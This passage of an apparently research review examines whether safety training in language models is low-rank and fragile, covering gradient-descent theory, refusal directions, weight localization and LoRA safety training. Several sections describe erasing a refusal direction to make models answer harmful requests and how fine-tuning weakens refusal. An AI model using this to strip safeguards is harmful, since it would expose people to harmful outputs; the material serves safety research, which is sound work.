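$$w_\infty = \left(\frac{\lVert w_\infty\rVert}{\lVert w_0\rVert}\right)^{\frac{L-1}{L}}P_\perp w_0 + P_\parallel w^*$$

With one layer the exponent is zero, which gives the earlier result. With more layers, the untouched part keeps its direction but changes in size, because the new data can't alter that part of the first layer, but the signal passes through $L-1$ later layers that do change. The proof assumes balanced layers, as in the matrix-factorization results. Each layer then has strength $\lVert w\rVert^{1/L}$, so together the later layers multiply the signal by $\lVert w\rVert^{(L-1)/L}$.

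Depth therefore allows data with no overlap to weaken a safety response. In one example, the model again starts from (1, 1, 0) and is fine-tuned on (0.6, 0, 0.8) with the answer 0.3, half its initial output. The safety response stays at 1 with one layer, falls to 0.93 with two balanced layers, and approaches 0.5 as the number of layers grows. If the answer is 1 instead, the safety response rises to 1.11 with two layers and approaches 1.67 as the number of layers grows.

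This theorem doesn't support link 2, because a balanced network with one output has rank-1 layers before, during and after fine-tuning, so gradient descent could not have reached a higher-rank solution instead. The rank-1 layers also hinder learning. Shachaf and colleagues prove that if training freezes the first layer, fine-tuning can only rescale the old function, since that layer has discarded every other input direction. They suggest that larger initial weights or several pretraining tasks would prevent this, and language models are pretrained on a great many tasks.

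With several outputs, the size of the pretrained weights matters because the low-rank bias depends on weights starting small. If both singular values in the earlier two-factor example start at 10, with targets of 10.4 and 10.1, the one with the smaller target has covered 97.3% of its distance by the time the other has covered 97.5%, compared with 2% from the original start of 0.001. The bias nearly disappears for directions that pretraining made strong, but directions that pretraining left near zero still grow slowly.

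### Reusing old features and adding new ones

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this difference between strong and weak directions affects the solution. It uses a diagonal linear network, in which each feature's coefficient is a first-layer weight times a second-layer weight. The network also subtracts the product of a second pair of weights, which allows negative coefficients. The features never mix, so the number of nonzero coefficients plays the role of rank, just as the number of nonzero entries is the rank of a diagonal matrix.

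After pretraining, they reset the network's output to zero but keep the strength of each feature in the first layer. Gradient flow then reaches the fitting solution with the smallest total penalty $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where $\beta_d$ is the new coefficient of feature $d$ and

$$q_k(z)=\tfrac14\Big[\,2z\,\text{arcsinh}\big(2z/\sqrt{k}\big)+\sqrt{k}-\sqrt{k+4z^2}\,\Big]$$

The number $k_d$ sets the shape of the penalty, and it depends on the feature's pretrained coefficient $b_d$. If the second layer restarts at zero,

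$$\sqrt{k_d}=2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(b_d/c)^2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The number $\lambda$ ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the first layer started larger than the second.

When $z$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{k}$, the penalty is close to $z^2/(2\sqrt{k})$. A squared penalty is lower when a response is spread over many features. For example, two coefficients of 0.5 have half the total penalty of one coefficient of 1. When $z$ is much larger than $\sqrt{k}$, the penalty is nearly proportional to $|z|$. Spreading then reduces the penalty very little, and the solution tends to use few features.

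When $c=0.001$ and $\lambda=0$, the penalty for giving a feature a new coefficient of 1 is 0.23 if its pretrained coefficient was 1. The penalty is 2.95, about 13 times as much, if pretraining never used the feature. Splitting the new coefficient over two features of the same kind cuts the penalty by nearly half for pretrained features but by only 12% for unused ones. Fine-tuning in this network therefore tends to reuse pretrained features, spread its changes over them, and add few new ones.

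Other initial scales give different behaviour. Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes and compare them on three tasks: one that needs only new features, one that needs all the old features, and one that needs a few of the old ones. The table uses $\gamma$ for the size of the second-layer weights when fine-tuning begins.

| Regime | Penalty | Where it occurs | Task it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
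| Rich, ignores pretraining | Near $\sum\lvert\beta_d\rvert$ | $\lambda$ near −1, small $\gamma$ | Only new features |
| Lazy, uses pretraining | Near $\sum\beta_d^2/\lvert b_d\rvert$ | Small $c$, $\lambda$ near 1 | All the old features |
| Lazy, ignores pretraining | Near $\sum\beta_d^2$ | Very large $c$ or $\gamma$ | None of the three |
| Rich, uses pretraining | Between the extremes | Small $c$ and $\gamma$, intermediate $\lambda$ | A few of the old features |

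No choice of scales gives both the strongest preference for few features and the strongest preference for reusing old ones. Suppose the penalty behaves locally like $|\beta_d|^p/|b_d|^r$, where $p$ lies between 1 (few features) and 2 (many). Anguita and colleagues prove that $r$ can't exceed $p-1$, so the strongest preference for reuse, $r=1$, requires $p=2$, which spreads the change across many features.

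They also tested the theory on a ResNet, which they pretrained on 98 kinds of image and fine-tuned on two others. Starting with smaller weights in the early layers improved its accuracy after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the final layer's activations used fewer dimensions than before, and most of the remaining dimensions came from pretraining, as expected in the rich regime that uses pretraining. But telling two kinds of image apart needs few dimensions anyway, so the drop alone is weak evidence about the bias of gradient descent. A small transformer trained on modular arithmetic also generally did better with smaller initial embeddings.

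Safety training differs from this theory because it does not reset the model's output to zero. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, keep the pretrained function in place. They let the imbalance between the two layers shrink towards zero while the pretrained coefficients stay fixed. Among solutions that fit the new data, gradient flow then favours those with the smallest value of

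$$\sum_{b_j=0}|\beta_j|+\sum_{b_i\neq0}\big(|\beta_i|-\text{sign}(b_i)\,\beta_i\big)$$

The penalty for a new feature is the absolute value of its coefficient. For an old feature, the penalty is zero if the coefficient keeps its sign or falls to zero, and twice the absolute value of the new coefficient if the sign flips. For example, suppose the pretrained coefficients are (2, −1, 0). Changing them to (0.5, −3, 0) or setting them all to zero incurs no penalty. The penalty is 0.5 for changing them to (2, −1, 0.5) and 1 for changing them to (−0.5, −1, 0).

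The sign matters because a product of two weights changes very slowly near zero during training, as in matrix factorization. This slows both adding a new feature, which starts near zero, and flipping a sign, which requires passing through zero. Training therefore adjusts the old features first and adds new ones later.

This leaves a preference for few features, but only among features that the starting model does not use. It also saves data. Without noise, and up to a constant factor and a small term for the chance of failure, Declèves and colleagues show that the number of examples needed is

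$$s+f+m\log D$$

Here $s$ is the number of features the task needs, $m$ the number of those that are missing or have the wrong sign, $f$ the number of old features the task doesn't need, and $D$ the total number of features. With a million features and a task that needs 100, the formula gives about 1,480 from scratch and 240 if pretraining has already supplied 90 of them with the right signs. The theorem assumes random Gaussian inputs. With noisy data, training also has to stop before it starts to fit the noise with irrelevant features.

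If the same penalty applied to safety, it would affect learning refusal but not losing it. Suppose safety training gives a new feature a coefficient of 1, which adds a penalty of 1. Later fine-tuning can return that coefficient to zero without any penalty, whether refusal depends on one feature or 50. The new data would still have to favour a lower coefficient, because the penalty alone doesn't remove refusal. But in this model, refusal can be easy to remove even if it isn't low-rank.

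### Repetitive refusals can make an update low-rank

A safety update could still have low rank for a reason that involves no bias towards low rank. For a layer with input $x_i$ on example $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the output error: the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient of the weight matrix is a sum of outer products,

$$G=\sum_i\delta_ix_i^\top$$

If every example's error points along one direction $u$, so that $\delta_i=a_iu$, the sum collapses:

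$$G=u\Big(\sum_i a_ix_i\Big)^\top$$

This matrix has rank 1 no matter how many examples there are or how much their inputs vary. A thousand different harmful requests can produce it if the model needs the same correction on all of them.

In a single linear layer, the argument covers the whole of fine-tuning and not just one step. Put the inputs in the columns of $X$ and the differences between the targets and the starting outputs in the columns of $E$. If the inputs are linearly independent, the nearest solution is

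$$\Delta W=E(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

and its rank equals the rank of $E$. When all the examples need the same correction, the nearest solution is itself a rank-1 update. Gradient descent reaches it because it is near.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, applies this reasoning to the first word of a refusal. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

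$$g_i=\sum_k p_{ik}w_k-w_{r_i}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $k$, $w_k$ is the output vector for that token, and $r_i$ is the first token of the target refusal. If every refusal begins with "I", then every gradient contains the same term, $-w_{\text{I}}$. The matrix of target tokens has a stable rank of exactly 1 divided by the share of the commonest opening. That is 1 if all refusals open alike, 1.25 if 80% do, and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common.

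The model's own predictions and its earlier layers can distort this pattern, so Labunets measured the gradients in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. With the model's weights fixed, the test paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals whose openings were drawn from a set of one to sixteen. More openings generally raised the stable rank of the gradients. In the last layer it levelled off quickly because the model's predictions did not change, but in a middle layer it was about 2.3 times as high.

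In a second experiment, Labunets trained the model on 40 harmless chemistry questions paired with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, and stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the time. The stable rank of the shift in activations that accompanied refusal rose with the number of openings. The questions and the training method stayed the same, so variety in the data changed how concentrated the shift was. This is one of the comparisons that can distinguish whether the concentration comes from a simple task or a biased optimiser, and it favours the simple task. However, the test was small, the runs took different numbers of steps, and the result concerns activations, not the rank of $\Delta W$.

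*Safety at One Shot* measures weight gradients more directly. In four chat models, the top 20 singular directions held between 86% and 95% of the gradient's squared size for a single refusal example. The directions from one general refusal overlapped with those from a whole batch by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Both results fit the idea of a shared error, but they also have a partly mathematical explanation. Each token can add at most one to a gradient's rank, and these examples are only a sentence or two long. The overlap score also rises with the rank of the batch gradient, and would be 1 for any example if the batch gradient had full rank.

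*Gradient-Free Optimization for Matrix functions* (2026) finds that gradients are also concentrated when language models learn ordinary tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, so the pattern is not specific to refusal. In one case, a rank-2 matrix matched the gradient of the key weights to within 5% in 124 of 144 attention heads. Sentiment has two possible answers, so the errors should lie mostly along one direction, because when one answer gains probability, the other tends to lose the same amount. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) cites a related theoretical result that in a two-layer nonlinear network with a single output and Gaussian inputs, the first layer's gradient has rank of about 1.

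Fine-tuning in general seems to produce lower-rank gradients than pretraining. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) summarises earlier work in which fine-tuning gradients had low effective rank and the weights stayed near their pretrained values. Pretraining gradients occupy many directions, which shift over time. Studies that find low-rank gradients in safety fine-tuning therefore need to compare them with gradients from other fine-tuning, as Altaf calls for with weight updates.

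The outer-product argument also depends less on the choice of optimiser than the matrix-factorization theory does. If a gradient has exactly rank 1, so do the matrix of its signs and Muon's step. Real gradients also contain weaker directions, which both sign-based updates and Muon can amplify.

### Does link 2 hold?

Link 2 does not hold in general. When a single linear layer is fine-tuned, it converges to the solution nearest its pretrained weights, even when a lower-rank solution exists. Diagonal networks support the narrower claim that fine-tuning adds few new features while freely changing the old ones, but the features in these networks are fixed in advance and never mix. Whether a language model behaves this way depends on how much of refusal it builds from features learned in pretraining, and none of these theories shows how much that is.

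Safety updates may still be low-rank, because repetitive refusals could make even the solution nearest the pretrained weights low-rank. Attributing the low rank to gradient descent would require comparing the update with that nearest solution on the same data, and none of the experiments here did so.

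## Is refusal carried by one direction in a model's activations?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that refusal is simple. It reported a single refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Harmful and harmless requests produce different activations on average, but the difference between two averages is always a single vector, so finding one doesn't show how many directions refusal uses. The evidence for a single direction came from two interventions by Arditi and colleagues. When they removed the activations' component along this vector, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, so refusal depended on it. When they added the vector during harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, one model refused a request for a one-sentence explanation of a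 machine learning algorithm, on the grounds that this would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

In Llama 3 8B, erasing the direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Most scores for general ability barely changed. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions and conspiracy theories, on which all 13 models lost 1.0 to 5.9 points.

The effect isn't always this strong. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Erasing the refusal direction found in that model reduced refusals from 99% to just 79%. Even where erasing one direction stops nearly all refusals, erasing a different one might do so too.

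### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for those other directions, requiring that each control refusal in both ways and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then searched for sets of perpendicular directions such that any mix of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The mixes from each set form a cone.

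Researchers found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how often erasing one led to a harmful answer. In cones with more dimensions, erasing the weakest sampled directions led to harmful answers much less often, though the decline was slower in larger Qwen models.

The directions in a cone are causal, because erasing them changes what the model does. But a single refusal mechanism can produce a cone. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two activation components exceeds 1.5, and harmful requests set both components to 1. Erasing either component leaves a sum of 1, and erasing any non-negative mix of the two leaves a sum between 0 and 1, so the model answers in every case. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the model's decision depends only on the sum.

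Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one direction weakened another in later layers, even though the two were perpendicular. They therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if erasing one left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. When they trained directions to meet this test, several still worked better than random ones, although each new direction tended to have less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than erasing the original direction.

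This is good evidence that several separate signals contribute to refusal, though they may still feed into one decision, as the two components do in the example. Wollschläger and colleagues also used the same target answers in the search for every direction, and they had generated those answers by manipulating the original direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

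### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as incomplete questions or requests for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

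With few exceptions, adding any of these directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as a person led the models to stress that they aren't human.

Erasing the directions produced larger differences. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts, from a pooled set, that were answered after the erasure.

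| Model | Best direction from one category | Direction from a mix of all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 73.5% | 87.1% |

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so the result suggests a large shared component with smaller components specific to each category. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly separates a common direction from what is specific to refusing for lack of knowledge and to refusing for safety. Both studies used controls with random directions or features, which indicate that the extra refusals are not just a result of disturbing the activations.

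### What a round of safety training changes

These studies used finished chat models, while Pan and colleagues compared one model before and after a round of safety training. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refuses plainly harmful requests, and trained it to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request or pressure the model to answer it. The average harmfulness score of its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

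They then fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones at each layer,

$$x_{\text{after}} \approx A\,x_{\text{before}} + b$$

and counted how many singular directions of $A-I$ accounted for most of the change. This count leaves out $b$, the part of the shift that all prompts share. After supervised fine-tuning, one direction was enough in each of the first ten layers. The number peaked around layer 20 of 32 and fell back to one at the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising to the end, perhaps because the preference pairs led to more varied answers.

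Erasing the strongest direction at layer 25 removed the trained model's ability to refuse. The evidence for the smaller directions is mixed. One at layer 14 is active on prompts that set up a fictional scenario and tell the model to begin by cheerfully agreeing. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing jailbreaks of this type but left its other refusals intact, so this direction has a causal role in refusing these jailbreaks.

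Two others at the same layer respond to hypothetical framing and to mentions of ChatGPT. Pan and colleagues identified these using relevance scores, which trace a quantity inside the network back to the words that contributed to it. The scores show only an association, so they don't establish what would happen without the direction. Suppressing most of the smaller directions together reduced refusals, so they matter as a group even where their individual roles are uncertain.

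### Why would a concept have a direction?

Researchers have found directions for many concepts besides refusal, including truthfulness and gender. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that next-token training and gradient descent together produce these directions.

Their simplified model of language consists of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open, and the next token settles them all. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open until "king" or "queen" follows. The language model assigns a vector $f$ to each context and a vector $g$ to each token, and a token is more probable when $f\cdot g$ is larger. Gender is linear if $g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})$, $g(\text{man})-g(\text{woman})$, and the differences for all other such pairs point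 the same way.

One argument uses the odds of the two tokens in a context $d$:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\,|\,d)}{p(\text{queen}\,|\,d)} = f(d)\cdot\big[g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big]$$

If these odds are the same for every pair of tokens in every context that leaves gender open, the right-hand side is also the same for every pair. The differences between token vectors must then match in all the directions those contexts span. This is a strong assumption, because in real text the odds of a male or female word depend on the context.

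The other argument needs no matching odds and relies on gradient descent. It considers contexts that do settle the concept, where one token of each pair should have a probability near zero. Let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be the vectors of a "yes" context and a "no" context, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The loss for each pair is

$$e^{-\Delta\cdot w_1}+e^{\Delta\cdot w_0}$$

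This is a classification problem with two data points and $\Delta$ as the classifier. Gradient descent on such a loss moves $\Delta$ towards the maximum-margin direction, as in the earlier results on classification and next-token prediction. Every token pair has the same two data points, so every pair's $\Delta$ ends up pointing the same way. For example, if $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_0=(0,1)$, every $\Delta$ approaches the direction of $(1,-1)$, wherever it starts.

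The proof holds the context vectors fixed, but a real model learns them at the same time. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which both sets of vectors train together, but it assumes that the vectors start at right angles to one another and have equal lengths. Both theorems cover only the part of the loss for a single concept. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, and training with Adam gave a similar pattern. In LLaMA-2, the vectors for matching concepts were also aligned, but less closely.

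The theory describes vectors at the model's output, while researchers usually find refusal directions in the middle layers. Even if it extends to those layers, it doesn't explain why safety would be fragile. It predicts a direction for every concept, so having one can't explain why refusal would be easier to undo than concepts like gender or French. It also doesn't imply that a weight matrix has low rank, since a model with a thousand concepts could have a thousand directions.

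### Did the direction exist before safety training?

If pretraining already creates the direction, safety training may only need to connect it to refusal. To check whether pretraining does, Arditi and colleagues measured the activations of four base models along the directions they had found in the corresponding chat models. Harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low, much as in the chat models. The directions therefore already separated the two kinds of request in the base models, though this comparison doesn't show that the base models used them to refuse.

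In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used interventions on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B to test whether one direction carries refusal. On average, the base models already refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the chat versions. Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests above 88%. Erasing the direction almost eliminated these refusals in Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

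The pretraining data complicate this conclusion, because Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT and their training text may include its refusals. The base version of LLaMA 1 was trained on older text and still refused about half of the harmful requests, but often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Erasing the direction did not stop it from refusing. A comment on the post reports that another base model, Pythia 12B, refused only 13% of the time with a plain prompt.

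Du and colleagues ran the reverse test, applying a direction computed from the base model's activations to the trained model, and got a different answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Erasing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but erasing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. The two directions had a very low cosine similarity. The direction for truthfulness, by contrast, changed little in post-training and worked in both models. Both studies included Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement.

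Both results can be true. A difference between average activations reflects everything that separates two sets of prompts, including topic and wording. Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ by (4, 1) in a base model and by (1, 8) in its chat version. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is only 0.36, and erasing the base model's direction from the chat model's difference leaves 93% of its length. But harmful prompts in the base model score about 1.5 higher on average than harmless ones along the chat model's direction.

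On this reading, pretraining supplies a weak form of the signal, and safety training strengthens it and links it to refusal. Refusal would then resemble the reused features in the diagonal networks, which fine-tuning can later weaken without any penalty.

### Which weights produce refusal?

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) intervened on weights instead of activations. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They tested two pairs of models, one built on Qwen (7 billion parameters) and one on Llama (8 billion).

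Each transformer layer contains attention matrices and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The largest test used the Qwen pair and 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the safety-trained model's MLP weights into the other model made it refuse 61 of these requests, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. The model with the copied MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests. In smaller tests on both pairs, copying the MLP weights again produced more refusals of harmful requests, at least 2.7 times as many as copying the attention weights. But the Qwen model's MLPs hold about seven times as many weights as its attention matrices, so their size may largely explain the gap.

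Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, choosing the most useful one at each step. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, but two results weaken this as evidence for a central location. On the 100 requests, these layers alone produced only 13 refusals, while another block produced 11. In one search on the Llama pair, no single block produced any refusals, and layers 8 to 11 were chosen first on a tiebreak that counted other safe answers.

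The effects of the blocks also didn't add up. Six of the seven blocks in the Qwen model produced 64 refusals, three more than all seven. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is localized, but the gap between 13 and 61 refusals shows that most of the effect required several blocks. A copied block may also work poorly because the layers around it come from another model, so the counts could understate its role in the original model.

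### Why one direction does not imply a low-rank update

The earlier example of an update that doubles every vector gave a single direction only because all the harmful requests lay along one line. But a full-rank update can also shift activations along one direction for every possible input. Suppose training changes a first matrix by the identity, which has rank 2 here, and the next matrix is

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

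An input $(a,b)$ then shifts the first matrix's output by $(a,b)$ and the second's by $(a+b)(1,1)$. Measuring activations after the second matrix reveals only one direction, because $B$ discards the rest.

Conversely, a rank-1 update can shift activations in more than one direction. Suppose two prompts have activations (0, −5) and (−5, 0) just before a ReLU, and the update adds (1, 1) to both. After the ReLU, the first prompt's activations shift by (1, 0) and the second's by (0, 1).

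The erasure experiments don't show the update's rank either. Erasing one direction is a rank-1 operation at each layer, but it can disable a behaviour that many larger weight changes produced together. An activation shift along one direction implies a rank-1 update only if the shift comes from a single matrix, is measured at that matrix's output, and is measured on inputs that span the input space. None of the activation studies meets these conditions, so the rank of safety updates has to be measured on the weights themselves or tested by training safety with rank-1 LoRA updates.

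## Are the weight changes made by safety training low-rank?

Link 3 is the claim that safety updates are low-rank. Whether it is true depends on how we measure rank. Suppose an update has 100 singular values, one of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. If we count the singular values above a threshold, such as 1% of the largest, the rank is 100. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, is only (100 + 99)/100 = 1.99.

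Entropy effective rank, which Arora and colleagues used for matrix completion, converts the singular values into shares of their total, $q_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, and then takes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big)$$

This gives 100 when all the singular values are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. In the example, the strong direction has a share of just 9%, and the result is about 88.

All three numbers are correct because the update has one strong direction and a long tail of weak ones that holds half of the total squared size. The count mostly reflects the length of the tail, while stable rank reflects the strength of the top direction. Papers that call fine-tuning updates "nearly full-rank" and papers that call them low-rank may therefore be describing the same kind of matrix.

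### Comparing updates with noise

Even a matrix of random numbers has a stable rank well below the maximum. If the entries of an $m\times n$ matrix are independent and have variance 1, their squares add up to about $mn$, and the largest singular value is about $\sqrt m+\sqrt n$. The stable rank is therefore close to

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2}$$

For a 1,000×1,000 matrix this is 250, a quarter of the maximum.

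Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of the base model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 general instructions with answers. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initializations of the same model. The table gives averages over 168 weight matrices, as fractions of the maximum rank, next to the values for the 100-direction example.

| Measure | Example | Fine-tuning update | Noise |
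|---|---|---|---|
| Count above 1% of the largest | 100 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| Entropy effective rank | 88 | 0.816 | 0.928 |
| Directions that hold 90% of the squared size | 81 | 0.541 | 0.716 |
| Stable rank | 1.99 | 0.097 | 0.436 |

The update has 97.3% of full rank when we count the singular values above 1% of the largest, which is hard to tell from the 99.6% for noise. But the update is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise when measured by stable rank. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of its squared size on average, compared with 0.6% for noise. The 1% threshold is also arbitrary, and raising it to 10% widens the gap in the count between the update and noise from 2% to 18%.

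In the model's 896×896 query matrices, the update's stable rank is about 29, compared with 226 for noise. The update is therefore much more concentrated than noise, but it can still involve dozens of directions. The strongest argument for a low-rank bias in language models can't explain this concentration, because it depends on weight decay and Altaf trained without it.

Wu and colleagues measured the effective rank of the whole matrix $W$ instead of the update. They found that post-training barely changes it and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf tested this reasoning on another small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The real post-training update changed the effective rank of the weights by 0.13%. A random update of the same size changed it by only 0.5%, but cut the base model's accuracy on school maths problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. The effective rank of $W$ can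 therefore stay almost the same whether an update improves the model or badly damages it.

### The same concentration without alignment data

To test whether alignment training causes the concentration, Altaf repeated the fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words in random order, using about the same number of training tokens. Altaf also did the same runs on a second model, SmolLM2-360M.

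The preference experiment trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers. It then repeated the training with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn.

| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen | Stable rank, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
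| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 0.053 | not run |
| Preferences, half swapped | 0.055 | not run |
| *Pretrained weights themselves* | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| *Noise* | 0.436 | 0.354 |

Instruction training doesn't stand out in either model. In Qwen, its value is almost the same as those for Wikipedia and code, and in SmolLM2 it falls between them. The choice of dataset makes some difference, since repeating the SmolLM2 runs with a new seed changed the values by at most 0.0003, much less than the gaps between datasets.

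The DPO result is more striking because the two models learned different things. On held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time, while the model trained with half the preferences swapped was at chance. Their updates nevertheless had the same size and nearly the same stable rank. The top 16 directions of the two updates also overlapped almost as much (0.27, where 1 means the same subspace) as those of two runs on real preferences (0.28). Some overlap is unsurprising because half of the pairs were the same in both datasets, but there is no sign that learning the preferences made the update more concentrated.

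Scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates, although a model can learn little from it beyond how often each word occurs. Altaf tested whether these updates mainly push the model towards common tokens, but the instruction and code updates did this too, so the result remains unexplained. Still, it shows that a low stable rank is not evidence that a model has learned something simple and specific, such as a switch for refusal.

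The training data affected the directions of an update more clearly than its rank. In Qwen, the directions of updates from two runs overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32 when the runs used the same kind of data and by 0.20 to 0.22 when they used different kinds. Random directions would overlap by at most 0.04. Safety updates could therefore have distinctive directions even if their rank is ordinary.

### Released models

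Companies train their models for much longer than this and on more varied data, so Altaf also measured 13 pairs of released checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters. The pairs include chat models and their base models, successive stages of OLMo 2, and models specialized for maths or code. The count was between 91% and 99% of full rank for every pair, while stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. For Qwen3-8B, the largest model, stable rank was 0.082, compared with 0.373 for noise.

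The chat models again showed no consistent difference from the other models. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B had a less concentrated update than the coding version of the same model (0.280 against 0.194), but at 1.5 billion parameters the instruction-tuned model had the more concentrated update (0.051 against 0.191). The most extreme values come from the DPO and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2. These values are unreliable because the updates were so small that 39% and 52% of their entries, respectively, disappeared when the developers stored the weights at low precision.

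An accidental comparison shows that stable rank can fail to distinguish a fine-tuning update from the difference between two unrelated models. The main published base model of OLMo 2 1B turned out not to be the one its developers had fine-tuned, and the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of zero. The difference between these unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real fine-tuning update.

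For link 3, the main gap in this evidence is that none of the controlled runs trained on refusals alone. They trained models of at most half a billion parameters on general instructions and preferences. Refusals are more repetitive than most answers, so a refusal-only update could be more concentrated than the updates in these runs. The other way to test link 3 is to limit the rank of the update in advance and see whether a model can still learn to refuse.

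### How many directions are enough?

LoRA limits the rank by freezing the original matrix $W$ and training two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, so the update's rank can't exceed $r$. The number $\alpha$ scales the update. At $r=1$, the update is a single column times a single row.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught refusal to three models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The models had 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Rank-one updates to the MLP matrices made the answers to 310 harmful requests about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and preserved much more of the models' ability in maths, science and coding. Among the several ranks tested on the 14-billion-parameter model, rank one gave the best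 balance between safety and accuracy on competition maths, and close to the best on science questions.

Rank one here means one direction per matrix. The 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers with three MLP matrices each, which makes 144 directions. Training just one matrix in each of 16 middle layers worked as well as training all 144 on maths and science, and only slightly worse on coding. These 16 rank-one changes have about 300,000 trainable numbers, or 0.002% of the model.

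This was an easy test because the training data was repetitive. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on DirectRefusal, a dataset from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In every example, the model's reasoning is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Such data can produce a rank-one update even if gradient descent has no bias towards low rank.

Training on more varied safety data may require changing the weights in more directions. Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or a dataset in which the model reasons at length about each harmful request. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% with DirectRefusal, but only to 30.8% with the longer reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not train on the more varied dataset or test jailbreaks.

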